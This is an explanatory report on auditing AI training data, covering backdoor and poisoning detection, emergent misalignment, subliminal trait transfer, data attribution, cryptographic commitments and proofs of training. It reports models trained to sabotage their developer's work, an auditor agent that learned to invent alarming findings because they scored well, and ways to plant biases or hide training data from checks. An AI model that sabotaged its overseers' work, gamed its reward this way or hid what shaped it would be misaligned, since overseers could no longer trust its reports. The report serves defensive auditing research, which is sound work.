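The auditor did much better in a game described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to hide it. A researcher working with an AI agent correctly distinguished these three from two harmless versions within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the saboteurs, because clear evidence in individual conversations got lost among thousands of others. Summaries of a dataset could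 hide a few bad examples in the same way, so people should also read the examples that software rates as most suspicious.

An auditor without the training data may be able to compare the model with the version from before fine-tuning. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, planted 10 to 50 examples among 1,000 harmless ones to make a model insert particular content whenever it did a particular task. Their method finds the tasks on which the two versions' predictions differ most, then looks for words or phrases that keep appearing in the fine-tuned version's answers but never in the earlier one's. It worked well across 216 poisoned models, with few false alarms. But it needs a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one, and it works best when the attack is strong.

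Auditors who use AI agents also have to test the agents. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit other models. At first it learned to manufacture alarming findings because these scored well. They kept false alarms low by including models with nothing planted in them. An auditor should test an agent on clean datasets before trusting what it finds in a developer's data.

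### Emergent misalignment

A reader may notice a problem in the data but underestimate it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow datasets, and the models began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Egler and colleagues explain that mildly harmful data in one field, such as insecure code or bad advice, can make a model adopt an "evil" persona. Insecure code in an educational dataset did not have this effect, so the code's apparent purpose seems to matter as well as its flaws.

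Each program in a set of insecure code has an ordinary bug, and the harm comes from what the whole set teaches the model about how to behave. An auditor looking for dangerous content might regard the set as a minor quality problem, and a reviewer counting failures would also miss the harm. The auditor therefore has to test the fine-tuned model on subjects unrelated to code. Those tests might still miss the bad behaviour, since Betley and colleagues also trained a version of the model that showed it only when a trigger was present.

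### Subliminal learning

Even a careful reader may find nothing wrong with data that produces subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in July 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes their experiment and a partial replication of it.

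The researchers first give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it in its instructions that it loves owls. They then ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and they remove any answers that refer to the trait. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same model as the teacher, without the instructions. They also train a second student on lists from a teacher without the trait, to separate the effect of the trait from the effect of training on numbers. Finally, they ask both students about their favourite animal.

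For each trait, van der Weijden and colleagues collected 30,000 answers from the teacher and used 10,000 of them for training. They also tested traits that Cloud and colleagues had not, including a preference for a politician. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, the student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the student trained on ordinary lists. The training also made the model more likely to name any favourite politician.

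Van der Weijden and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from lists written by an ordinary one. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a person reading the lists would have almost no chance of telling them apart.

The effect varies a great deal. Another model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on lists from teacher models that favored those animals. Chess moves transmitted traits less well than numbers, and single digits transmitted them better than longer numbers, which van der Weijden and colleagues had not expected. An auditor would therefore find it hard to predict which datasets are risky from the kind of text they contain.

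The original effect seems to depend on the student and teacher sharing a base model, the model from which both were made. Cloud and colleagues found almost no effect when they trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher outputs, and learning to imitate those numbers moves the student towards the trait only when both models started from the same weights.

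*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more specific explanation, identifying a direction in the teacher's internal activity that corresponds to the trait. Students trained on numbers from a model pushed in the "cat" direction named cats about 20 times as often as the original model did. When the experimenters removed that direction while generating the data, the student did not learn the trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that other researchers have proposed different explanations. One is that particular tokens happen to be linked to the trait. Another is that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. If LoRA is the cause, the risk could be smaller for developers that train all of a model's weights.

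Shared base models are common in practice, since a developer may well use one version of its model to generate data for the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also found that once a trait had reached the first student, it faded only slowly as each student became the teacher of the next. An auditor would therefore need to know about earlier models that generated training data as well as the latest one.

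*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a trait related to its teacher's, so testing for the teacher's exact trait can also miss what was transferred. For example, a teacher that loves emerald might produce a student that prefers another colour.

A model can pass on a trait even when it only grades another model's outputs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of numbers or invented words, which a judge model with an assigned favourite animal then scored. Each student saw only its own lists and the judge's scores. In 17 of 48 setups, the student's preferences shifted towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi found no such effect when the judge came from another model family. They also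 tried judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these preferences passed to the students.

Egler and colleagues' auditor detected subliminal learning less often than any other attack. When it did flag a case, it was often because it had misclassified the repeated request to "give only the numbers" as an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards. Filtering may not help either, since Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a planted bias survived all 11 data-level defences they tested and could pass between unrelated models.

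### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

When reading the data does not explain a behaviour, an auditor can try data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to it. The most direct method would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but repeating this for 100,000 examples would take 100,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing each example without retraining.

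The auditor first chooses something to measure, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular answer. Call this m. The gradient of m, written ∇m, shows how m would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. The auditor also calculates the gradient of the loss for a training example z. The loss, L(z), measures how badly the model predicts that example, and training changes the weights to reduce it. The estimated effect of giving the example slightly more weight in training is:

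influence of z on m ≈ −∇m · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The result is positive if learning the example makes the answer more likely, and negative if less likely. H is a matrix that describes how the gradient of the loss on all the training data changes as the weights change. Its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so practical methods use approximations.

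Calculating a gradient for an example takes about as much computing as training on that example once, so doing this for the whole example corpus would take roughly as much as pretraining the model. An auditor could instead use a text search to pick out a few million documents and calculate influence only for those. With a post-training set of 100,000 examples, the auditor could calculate influence for all of them. Available software includes *dattri-LLM* (2026), a library for data attribution on large language models.

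The main uncertainty is whether the estimates are right. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where small changes no longer reduce the loss, but developers usually stop training large models before then. It also ignores the order in which the model sees the data. Other methods add up each example's effect over the course of training, but they also have errors, which *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines.

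Researchers can check the estimates by retraining the model without the examples rated most influential. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, this check took about 5,700 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one graphics chip for nearly eight months. Checking a frontier model would take far more computing time, so an auditor would probably have to rely on results from smaller models.

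*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is to help researchers learn why certain examples mattered. An auditor could treat the most influential examples as leads to investigate. If a model favours one airline, for instance, the top examples might be travel conversations written by the same contractor.

In a case of subliminal learning, the examples ranked most influential might be lists of numbers with no visible connection to the trait. But if most of them came from the same generator, the auditor could ask the developer to repeat the fine-tuning without that generator's data. If the trait disappeared, that would be much better evidence of the cause than an influence estimate. An audit could include repeating a small fine-tuning run, but repeating pretraining would take too much compute.

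### What to check in each kind of data

The auditor should screen every demonstration with software and have people read the ones rated most suspicious. It should look closely at repeated instructions, strange strings and encoded text, because it can try them on the finished model. It should also look for sets of examples that share a fault, such as insecure code or careless medical advice, even if each fault is minor. If it finds such a set, the developer can fine-tune another copy of the model with the set left out of the data, and the auditor can compare how the two versions behave on unrelated subjects.

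An auditor needs statistics to interpret preference comparisons. Suppose that in 400 comparisons only one of the two replies recommends a film, and that reply is the preferred one 240 times. If recommending a film made no difference, the expected number would be 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so 240 is very unlikely to be chance. The replies with film recommendations might still be better in other ways, so the auditor can also give the reward model pairs of replies that differ only in the recommendation. An auditor who tests hundreds of features should set a stricter threshold, because about one in 20 harmless features will be at least two standard deviations from the expected number by chance.

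The auditor also needs the instructions given to the people or models that labelled the comparisons. If these say to prefer "balanced" answers, the auditor should check how the labellers applied that on disputed subjects. Having independent reviewers relabel a sample would show where the original labels consistently differ from theirs.

Synthetic documents often come from a few templates, so an auditor can read every template even if they produced millions of documents. The auditor should compare the templates with the developer's published specification and search for documents about the model itself or about how developers score its answers. In Anthropic's auditing game, such documents taught the model which biases to exploit. The auditor should also check a sample of the finished documents, because the model that wrote them may not have followed the templates closely.

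For reinforcement learning tasks, the grader matters as much as the tasks. The auditor should give it wrong answers, faked test results and attempts to flatter it, and see which of these score well. The auditor should also read the highest-scoring saved attempts. If the grader is a model, the auditor needs its exact version and full instructions. A grader from a different model family can score a sample of the same attempts, and people can then review the cases where the two scores differ most. This would reveal an obvious bias, such as higher scores for rude answers, but probably not shifts as subtle as those in Kim and Choi's animal experiments.

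The auditor should establish which model generated each synthetic example. The provider, version and date specified in China's companion standard would not have revealed the teacher's love of owls, because that trait came from instructions the student never saw. A useful record would also include the generator's full instructions, any fine-tuning it had received, and its base model. If the student has the same base model, the auditor should test it for the generator's traits and related ones. A different base model lowers the risk of ordinary subliminal learning, but Draganov and colleagues' result means it doesn't rule out a planted bias.

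All of these checks depend on accurate records from the developer. If a developer names the wrong generator, or leaves out a batch of 10,000 number lists, the auditor may find no sign of it in the remaining data.

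## Proof-of-Training-Data and cryptographic commitments

To catch missing or false records, the auditor needs a way to tie the records to the model. Cryptography can easily do part of this by exposing any change a developer makes to a dataset after a certain date. Proving that the developer trained the model on that dataset is much harder. Researchers have come close for models of up to about 2 billion parameters, and for the fine-tuning of somewhat larger ones.

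### Hashing a corpus into one root

A cryptographic commitment is a published value that binds a developer to a dataset without revealing it. To make one for the example corpus, the developer first computes a hash of each document. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The 100 billion hashes take up 3.2 terabytes and fit on one hard disk.

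The developer then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 50 billion hashes. A second round leaves 25 billion. After 37 rounds, only one 32-byte hash remains, called the root. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. If the developer changes one letter of one document, that document's hash changes, and so does every hash on the path from it to the root.

To prove that a document is in the tree, the developer supplies the document and the neighbouring hash from each round, a total of 37 hashes. The auditor hashes the document, joins the result to the first neighbouring hash, hashes the pair, and repeats the process with each remaining neighbour. If the final value equals the published root, the document was in the committed set. The 37 hashes take up 1,184 bytes, and doubling the size of the corpus would add only one more hash.

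Hashing the corpus would take the developer little computation. At about four bytes per token, the example corpus is roughly 400 terabytes of text, which a single processor core could hash in under five days at a gigabyte per second.

A commitment also makes random sampling more trustworthy. Once the developer has published the root, the auditor can pick random positions in the tree and ask for the documents there. The developer can't replace an embarrassing document with a harmless one, because the replacement wouldn't match the root. If the developer says it has lost a document, the auditor should count that document as a failure.

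An auditor who has the full list of hashes can also search it for exact copies of known files, as LAION did with abuse images, without seeing any of the text. However, a publisher with the same list could check whether the developer had used a particular book. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each document before hashing it, but then the auditor can't search the list either without the developer's help.

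*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes hashing each example together with its source, its licence and a fingerprint of the code that processed it. The root then commits the developer to the provenance records as well as the text. A developer can still record a false source, but nobody can correct it later without changing the root.

None of this shows that the developer trained the model on the committed documents. A developer could publish the root of a cleaned corpus, train on a different one, and still correctly answer every request for a document.

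### From Proof-of-Learning to Proof-of-Training-Data

The first attempts to link a model to its training came from disputes over ownership. In 2021 Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning, in which the person who trains a model saves copies of its weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Someone who stole the finished model would not have these checkpoints. To test a claim of ownership, a checker repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and sees whether the result matches the second checkpoint. Other researchers soon found ways to fake the checkpoints.

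In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) adapted Proof-of-Learning to training data and called the new problem Proof-of-Training-Data. It is harder because a developer with something to hide might be willing to spend far more on a fake than the original training cost. Proof-of-Learning only has to stop fakes that cost less than the original training, since a thief who spent more could have trained a model instead.

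In Proof-of-Training-Data, the developer gives the auditor a training transcript. It contains the data in the order used for training, the code and settings needed to repeat the run, and the checkpoints. The auditor has to establish that this data produced the checkpoints, and that the developer could not have found a different dataset that leads to the same checkpoints.

The auditor could in theory repeat the whole training run, though rounding differences between runs would keep the final weights from matching exactly. Choi and colleagues reject this approach because a government that used it routinely would need as much computing power for audits as all the developers combined. They instead propose three checks that need less computing power.

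### Deriving the random seed from the data

Training starts from random weights and usually takes the documents in random order. A computer generates both from a number called a seed. A developer that can freely choose the starting weights and the order can cheat by starting the reported run from weights close to those of a model it trained on secret data. It can also write or reorder documents so that each update pushes the weights towards that model.

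Choi and colleagues take away this freedom by computing the seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and ∘ means joining values end to end. The developer picks the last term, r, a 32-bit random number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. An auditor can recompute the seed from the document hashes alone.

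Changing a single bit of any document changes the seed, which puts the documents in an unrelated order. Until a developer has finalised the whole dataset, it doesn't know which documents will come up at step 5,000 or what the weights will be then, so it can't write a document that will push the weights in a particular direction at that step.

Some developers, including those of Motif 3 and Solar Open 2, change the data mixture during training. Choi and colleagues allow for this by randomizing the order of data within a planned mixture. When datasets arrive one after another, they compute a new seed for each, which works if every dataset is large enough that the developer can't try all the possible orders. The auditor would then need a separate commitment for each stage of training.

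### The memorisation test

The second check relies on models briefly remembering what they have just been trained on. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define:

memorisation M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

A lower loss means a better prediction. The held-out documents are the ones that come last in the order set by the seed, and the developer leaves them out of training. If the average held-out loss is 3.20 and the loss on d is 3.12, the memorisation score is 0.08. Some texts are easier to predict than others whether or not the model has seen them, so the change from one checkpoint to the next is more informative:

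jump at checkpoint i = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Choi and colleagues found that documents' scores jump the most, on average, at the checkpoint immediately after the model trains on them. The scores then decline slowly as the model forgets the documents. If a developer invented checkpoint 7, the scores of the documents listed for that part of the run would not jump there.

The auditor can also use the jumps to limit how much of the listed data the developer could have skipped. Take the value that separates the lowest tenth of jumps among held-out documents from the rest. If the model really trained on a document, its jump should rarely fall below that value. Suppose 4% of the documents listed for a segment, the part of the run between two checkpoints, do fall below it. The rule is:

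share skipped ≤ share of the segment below the cutoff / share of held-out documents below the cutoff

In this case, the developer could have skipped at most 40% of the segment (4% / 10%). The true figure may be much lower, so the auditor would treat a high maximum as a reason to look more closely.

Choi and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They also examined published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters from Pythia, an open model family whose exact data order is public. The memorisation effect was clearer in the larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the updates get smaller.

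The auditor needs only about 1% of the documents in each segment. At that sampling rate, the seed and memorisation checks together use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training run.

### Retraining selected segments

For the third check, the auditor loads checkpoint i−1, trains on the documents listed for the next segment, and compares the result, Ŵᵢ, with the developer's checkpoint Wᵢ:

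error = distance(Ŵᵢ, Wᵢ) / average of distance(Ŵᵢ, Wᵢ₋₁) and distance(Wᵢ, Wᵢ₋₁)

Dividing by the average distance the weights moved lets the auditor use the same standard for every segment. An honestly reported segment still gives a small error, again because of rounding, so the auditor has to set a tolerance. This check takes far more computing than the other two. Retraining one of the 18 GPT-2 segments takes about 5.6% of the computing used for the whole run. The auditor would therefore retrain segments that looked suspicious in the other checks, plus a few chosen at random.

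Choi and colleagues simulated four ways of cheating:

| What the developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden large change in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | No jump in memorisation where there should be one |
| Skips 5%, 50% or 95% of the listed data | Too many documents with low jumps |
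| Trains on extra, unlisted data in one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, which retraining confirms |

The last case matters most to an auditor looking for hidden data. The memorisation test did not help, because an auditor can't test documents without knowing they exist. Retraining did reveal the extra data, both when it was 50% more web text and when it was 5% more data in the form of code.

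### Small additions, reinforcement learning and access

Choi and colleagues state that their checks cannot detect small additions of data, and so cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. The smallest addition they tested was about 25 million tokens, in a segment of the GPT-2 run that contained about 490 million. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the poisoning experiment totaled about 420,000 tokens, roughly a sixtieth of that addition.

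A developer might also hide a larger addition by leaving out an equal amount of listed data, so that the weights change by a normal amount, or by temporarily using smaller updates than it reports. It could also edit the weights directly to insert a backdoor. Choi and colleagues describe their checks as an opening proposal and expect other researchers to find new attacks.

Exact replay would solve part of the problem. Donaghy and colleagues' method for OPEN-1B fixes the order of every calculation, which removes the need for a tolerance, so an auditor would detect even one extra document in any step they repeated. The auditor would still have to repeat the right steps, and the chance of missing every falsified step follows the same formula as for reading documents at random.

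If a developer spread 250 secret documents over 250 training steps, an auditor who repeated 1% of the steps would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. If the developer packed them into five steps, the chance would be only about 5%. Fifty secret documents would easily fit in each step, since a step on 50 million tokens would use 50,000 documents as long as those in the example corpus. However, Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents throughout training in their main experiment, so packing them together is less certain to work.

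Proof-of-Training-Data checks only whether the developer's list of training data is complete, so even perfect replay would not flag poisoned pages that the developer collected in an ordinary crawl and listed honestly.

The method does not cover reinforcement learning either, because a developer can't compute a seed in advance from data the model generates during training. This is a serious gap for frontier models.

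Finally, the auditor must have hardware that can repeat parts of the run, and must see the data, the weights and the training code, all of which developers regard as trade secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

### Re-running training at a larger scale

More recent methods rely less on statistics and more on recording the training run as it happens. The most ambitious of them is *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), which argues that a model can remember the declared data and still have been trained on undeclared data, so memorisation tests have low detection rates for additions.

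At every training step, their software records hashes of the data batch and the optimiser's state (the running averages that help determine each update), along with compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. Each record also includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or alter a step without causing a mismatch. The software also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that they followed the declared procedure.

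The fingerprint comes from multiplying each weight matrix by a smaller fixed matrix and hashing the result. Liu and Sharma prove that changing only a few weights would alter the fingerprint. To cheat without altering it, a developer would have to change many weights at once, which is easier to catch when the software repeats a step.

The system was tested on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest model took at most 19% longer and needed at most 11% more memory. Anyone can then ask whether the model trained on a particular text. If the training data is public, the records can support either answer. If only the weights are public, the system protects against a developer that secretly used a text, but not against one that falsely claims to have left it out.

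The scheme's weak point is that the recording software runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer can't copy, modify or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for academic leaderboards, their main target, but a frontier company has the staff and the motive to try. They also describe a stronger version that replaces the assumption with cryptographic proofs but runs more slowly.

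Storage is another obstacle. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system called AFTUNE, which divides fine-tuning into blocks of layers and steps and saves the model's state only at the edges of each block. An auditor can later pick a block and recompute it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that AFTUNE slowed training by 11% to 36%. AFTUNE stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples for a model with 14 billion parameters.

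At that rate, a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples would need 9 to 15 terabytes of storage, which any developer could afford. The 100 billion documents of the example corpus would need 9 to 15 million terabytes, even if the model were no larger. Recording this much detail is therefore practical for post-training but not for pretraining.

*SciCheck* (2026) reduces storage by running checks during training. After each full pass through the data, the trainer hashes that pass's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The segments to be verified are then drawn at random, and the trainer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. A frontier developer may train on most of its data only once, so it would have to do this at shorter intervals.

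### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Every method so far requires somebody to see the data or repeat some of the training. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid both by letting the developer prove that it trained the model on the committed data without revealing anything else about the model or the data.

To make such a proof, the developer rewrites the calculation as a huge set of equations between whole numbers, commits to every intermediate value, and then answers random challenges about those values. For example, when multiplying large matrices, it might claim that about a billion products add up to a certain total. A technique called sumcheck reduces this claim to 30 short rounds, each of which halves the number of terms left to check. In every round, the developer must give an answer consistent with its last one before it learns the next random number. A developer that starts with a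 false total will almost certainly contradict itself.

The auditor can often check the finished proof in under a second, but producing it is slow. The developer must account for every intermediate value in training, and these take up far more space than the model. Xia and colleagues cite about 2.9 terabytes of memory, allocated one layer at a time, for a single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model.

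*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, an early audit system for modern neural networks. The developer commits to its data and final weights and proves each training step. Outsiders can then propose a test of the hidden data or model, and the developer runs it and proves the reported result is correct. For MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, proving one training step on one image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision.

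ZkAudit is especially relevant to the content question because it can run almost any program as the test. In one demonstration, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved whether any of 1,020 training pictures of flowers resembled a copyright holder's work, at a cost of $108, or about 10 cents a picture. In principle, a developer could use the same method to prove how many documents a classifier had flagged as weapons-related. At 10 cents a document, however, checking the example corpus would cost about $10 billion. The result would also depend on the classifier's accuracy, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say the system does not protect against data poisoning.

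Later systems handle language models but prove only fine-tuning. They use LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights, so there is less to prove. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved complete LoRA training steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Akgül and colleagues' system also proves that the examples came from the committed dataset and stayed within declared quotas, such as a maximum number of medical examples per pass. That could help check for skew, but the proof relies on the developer's labels, so a mislabelled example would count towards the wrong quota.

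In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), the developer instead commits to the weights of a finished model before the auditor chooses some text. The developer then proves the model's loss on that text without revealing the weights. Because the auditor chooses last, the developer can't prepare the model for the test.

The PoT ("proof of training") system does not prove anything about the training data. It can help with the effect question, for example by letting an auditor test how a secret model responds to harmful requests. An unusually low loss on a passage may suggest that the model has memorised it, but the passage might also just be easy to predict.

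| System | What each proof covers | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One training step on one picture | 3.5 million | 48–328 seconds |
| zkLoRA, Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step, with data from the committed set | Not reported | 17–31 seconds |
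| zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues | Loss of a finished model on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues | Loss of a finished model on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The times come from different hardware and settings, so they are only a rough guide. Liang and colleagues' figures are also sums of timings for separate operations on synthetic numbers, and a complete proof might take longer.

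A developer could already feasibly prove a modest fine-tuning run. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps. At Akgül and colleagues' speeds, proving these steps one after another would take 15 to 27 hours. When Xia and colleagues ran the zkLoRA software themselves, proving one step for the 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds. At that rate, 3,125 steps would take about 12 days.

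Proving a full pretraining run is impractical for now. Liao and colleagues' proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the training steps. At that ratio, proving a three-month pretraining run on the same hardware would take 250 years. The ratio would probably be worse for pretraining, because it changes all the weights.

Auditors would also have to check the proving software, because a mathematically sound method can fail if the program leaves out a step. Xia and colleagues changed a model's weights in a modified version of one public system for proving a model's outputs, and a proof still passed because the code did not tie the weights to the claim.

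### What to commit, and when

Xia and colleagues suggest a compromise, which they call "commit first, prove later". The developer commits to its data and intermediate results throughout training, which is fairly cheap, and produces proofs or repeats steps only when an auditor asks. A later audit then depends on what the developer committed to and when:

| When | What the developer should commit to |
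|---|---|
| When data arrives | Each file and its source |
| After filtering | The documents it kept and the ones it removed |
| Before each stage of training | The documents, their order and weighting, the starting weights, the code and settings, and the random seed |
| During training | Checkpoints and the batches used between them |
| During reinforcement learning | The tasks, the model's attempts, their scores and the exact grader |
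| Before the auditor chooses what to check | The final weights and the complete set of records |

Commitments made before training do the most to prevent a developer from inventing a training history. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking training by repeating parts of it, fixes the starting model, dataset, training rules, seeds and data order before the first step. Akgül and colleagues likewise have the developer publish hashes of the dataset, starting weights and training plan in advance. A developer that commits only after training can first delete a folder of chemistry papers, and every document the auditor requests will still match the root.

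Reinforcement learning needs a different schedule because the model's attempts don't exist before training. The developer can commit to the tasks and the grader beforehand, then to each batch of attempts as the model produces it. These commitments stop the developer from rewriting the attempts after somebody discovers that the model cheats, though they don't prove that the model learned only from those attempts.

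The auditor must choose what to check only after the developer has committed to everything that could be checked. *ReplayAudit* (2026) sets out this order for fine-tuning that a client outsources to another company. The client publishes the root of its dataset before training starts. The company then trains the model, records each step, and seals the records. A public source of random numbers then determines which steps the auditor will repeat. If the company knew these steps in advance, it could behave honestly on them alone. *ReplayAudit* tested a version that used locally generated random numbers and left out the proofs that each batch came from the committed dataset, so the full procedure still needs testing.

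Someone other than the developer should record the date of each commitment and the training run it belongs to, for example in a public log. If the run isn't recorded, a developer could commit to ten versions of a corpus and later present the cleanest one as the training data. When the developer adds data partway through a run, it should publish a new commitment and leave the old one in place.

The developer also has to keep the data, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash. If the law requires the developer to delete a document, such as an abuse image or someone's medical record, it can keep the hash so that the auditor can still verify the rest of the tree. The auditor should ask for a dated reason for each deletion, since a developer could falsely claim a legal requirement to get rid of unfavorable evidence.

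If a developer has already trained a model without commitments, a root published now fixes only the version of the corpus that the developer chooses to present. If the developer kept its checkpoints, the auditor can still run the memorisation test and retrain some segments. But the developer chose the seed and the data order freely, so the auditor can't rule out a fabricated history as confidently as it could for a model trained with commitments. Small post-training sets are easier to audit because the developer can repeat the fine-tuning while the auditor watches, then compare the result with the released model.

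## Inspection without handing over the data: remote queries, secure rooms and escrow

A commitment stops a developer from quietly swapping documents, but the auditor still has to search them. Few developers would send an outsider their whole corpus, because it holds trade secrets and personal information and because publishers are suing over its contents. The auditor can instead send code to run on the data, or inspect the data in a secure room. A developer could also deposit a copy with a custodian, who would open it only under agreed conditions.

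### Remote queries: the EleutherAI and OpenMined test

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for analysing private data, describes a trial of remote searching in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, hosted a private dataset, and an outside evaluator searched it with PySyft, OpenMined's free program.

The evaluator used mock data, which had the same structure as the real data but none of its content, to write and test a search program. The evaluator then submitted the program to EleutherAI, which could ask for changes or approve it. The approved program ran on the real documents, and the evaluator received the results.

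The dataset had more than 200,000 documents, most of them ordinary web text. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) added a private collection with a lot of text about three fairly harmless stand-ins for more dangerous pathogens: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza viruses and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

The program ranked documents by TF-IDF, a standard formula for keyword searches. In its simplest form, a document's score for a term is:

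score = how often the term appears in the document × log(all documents / documents containing the term)

A word that appears in every document scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A rare word such as "subtilis" scores highly wherever it appears.

| Search term | Share of documents returned | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" | 0.03% | 0.60 | 0.11 |
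| "influenza" | 0.03% | 0.57 | 0.21 |

OpenMined suggests that "subtilis" did best because people write it in fewer ways. Many of the documents the searches missed were about commercial products and laboratory reagents.

The aim was only to find out whether the dataset contained text about each agent. One correct match is enough to show that it did, so even the RSV search succeeded. Showing that it contained none is much harder, because a search with a recall of 0.57 has a 43% chance of missing any one relevant document. If five relevant documents existed and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all five would be about 1.5%. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, since a search that misses one reagent catalogue will probably miss the others.

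The evaluator never read the flagged documents. EleutherAI's staff inspected about 60 of them and released only a summary. In a real audit, this would leave the developer to judge its own data. OpenMined suggests that a developer could release small samples so the evaluator can see what went wrong with a search. If the documents are too sensitive to release, an expert both sides trust could read them on the developer's premises.

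The researchers could calculate recall because they knew which documents were about the three agents. An auditor of a real corpus would not know which documents were relevant. OpenMined advises evaluators to measure a search's performance before running it remotely, and the auditor could also test the search with planted documents, as in a test of a content filter.

A larger corpus would produce far more matches. If a search matched 0.03% of the example corpus, it would flag 30 million documents, so the auditor would need the program to count and sort the matches and draw a random sample for people to read. The auditor also has to specify in the code what to search for. An auditor could learn from mock data how the developer stores conversations, but not that one contractor's conversations all praise the same airline.

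The most serious gap is that the evaluator could not confirm the approved code had run on the promised data. OpenMined lists this as future work. EleutherAI had no reason to cheat in a demonstration, but a developer facing a bad result might run the code on a cleaned copy of the data or report a different number.

An auditor can make cheating riskier by including searches whose answers it already knows. For example, it could draw random documents from the committed corpus and later ask how many documents in the corpus contain a distinctive sentence from one of those it drew. An answer of zero would show that the result was false. But a developer that remembered which documents the auditor had drawn could answer those searches honestly and falsify the rest.

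### Secure rooms: the inspection of OpenAI's training data

Copyright lawsuits have given outsiders a more direct look at a frontier developer's data. In September 2024, authors including Sarah Silverman and Paul Tremblay agreed with OpenAI on rules for inspecting its training data in their California case. Futurism reported that this was the first time OpenAI had let an outside party view the data.

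Reviewers had to work at OpenAI's San Francisco office on a computer with no internet or network access. They had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a visitor's log, and they could take notes but not copy training data into them, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge adopted the rules soon afterwards.

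The New York Times and other publishers have a separate case against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. The court's public *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) sets out detailed inspection rules. The rules cover only data that Microsoft held for post-training OpenAI's models, but an auditor could use them as a template.

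| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
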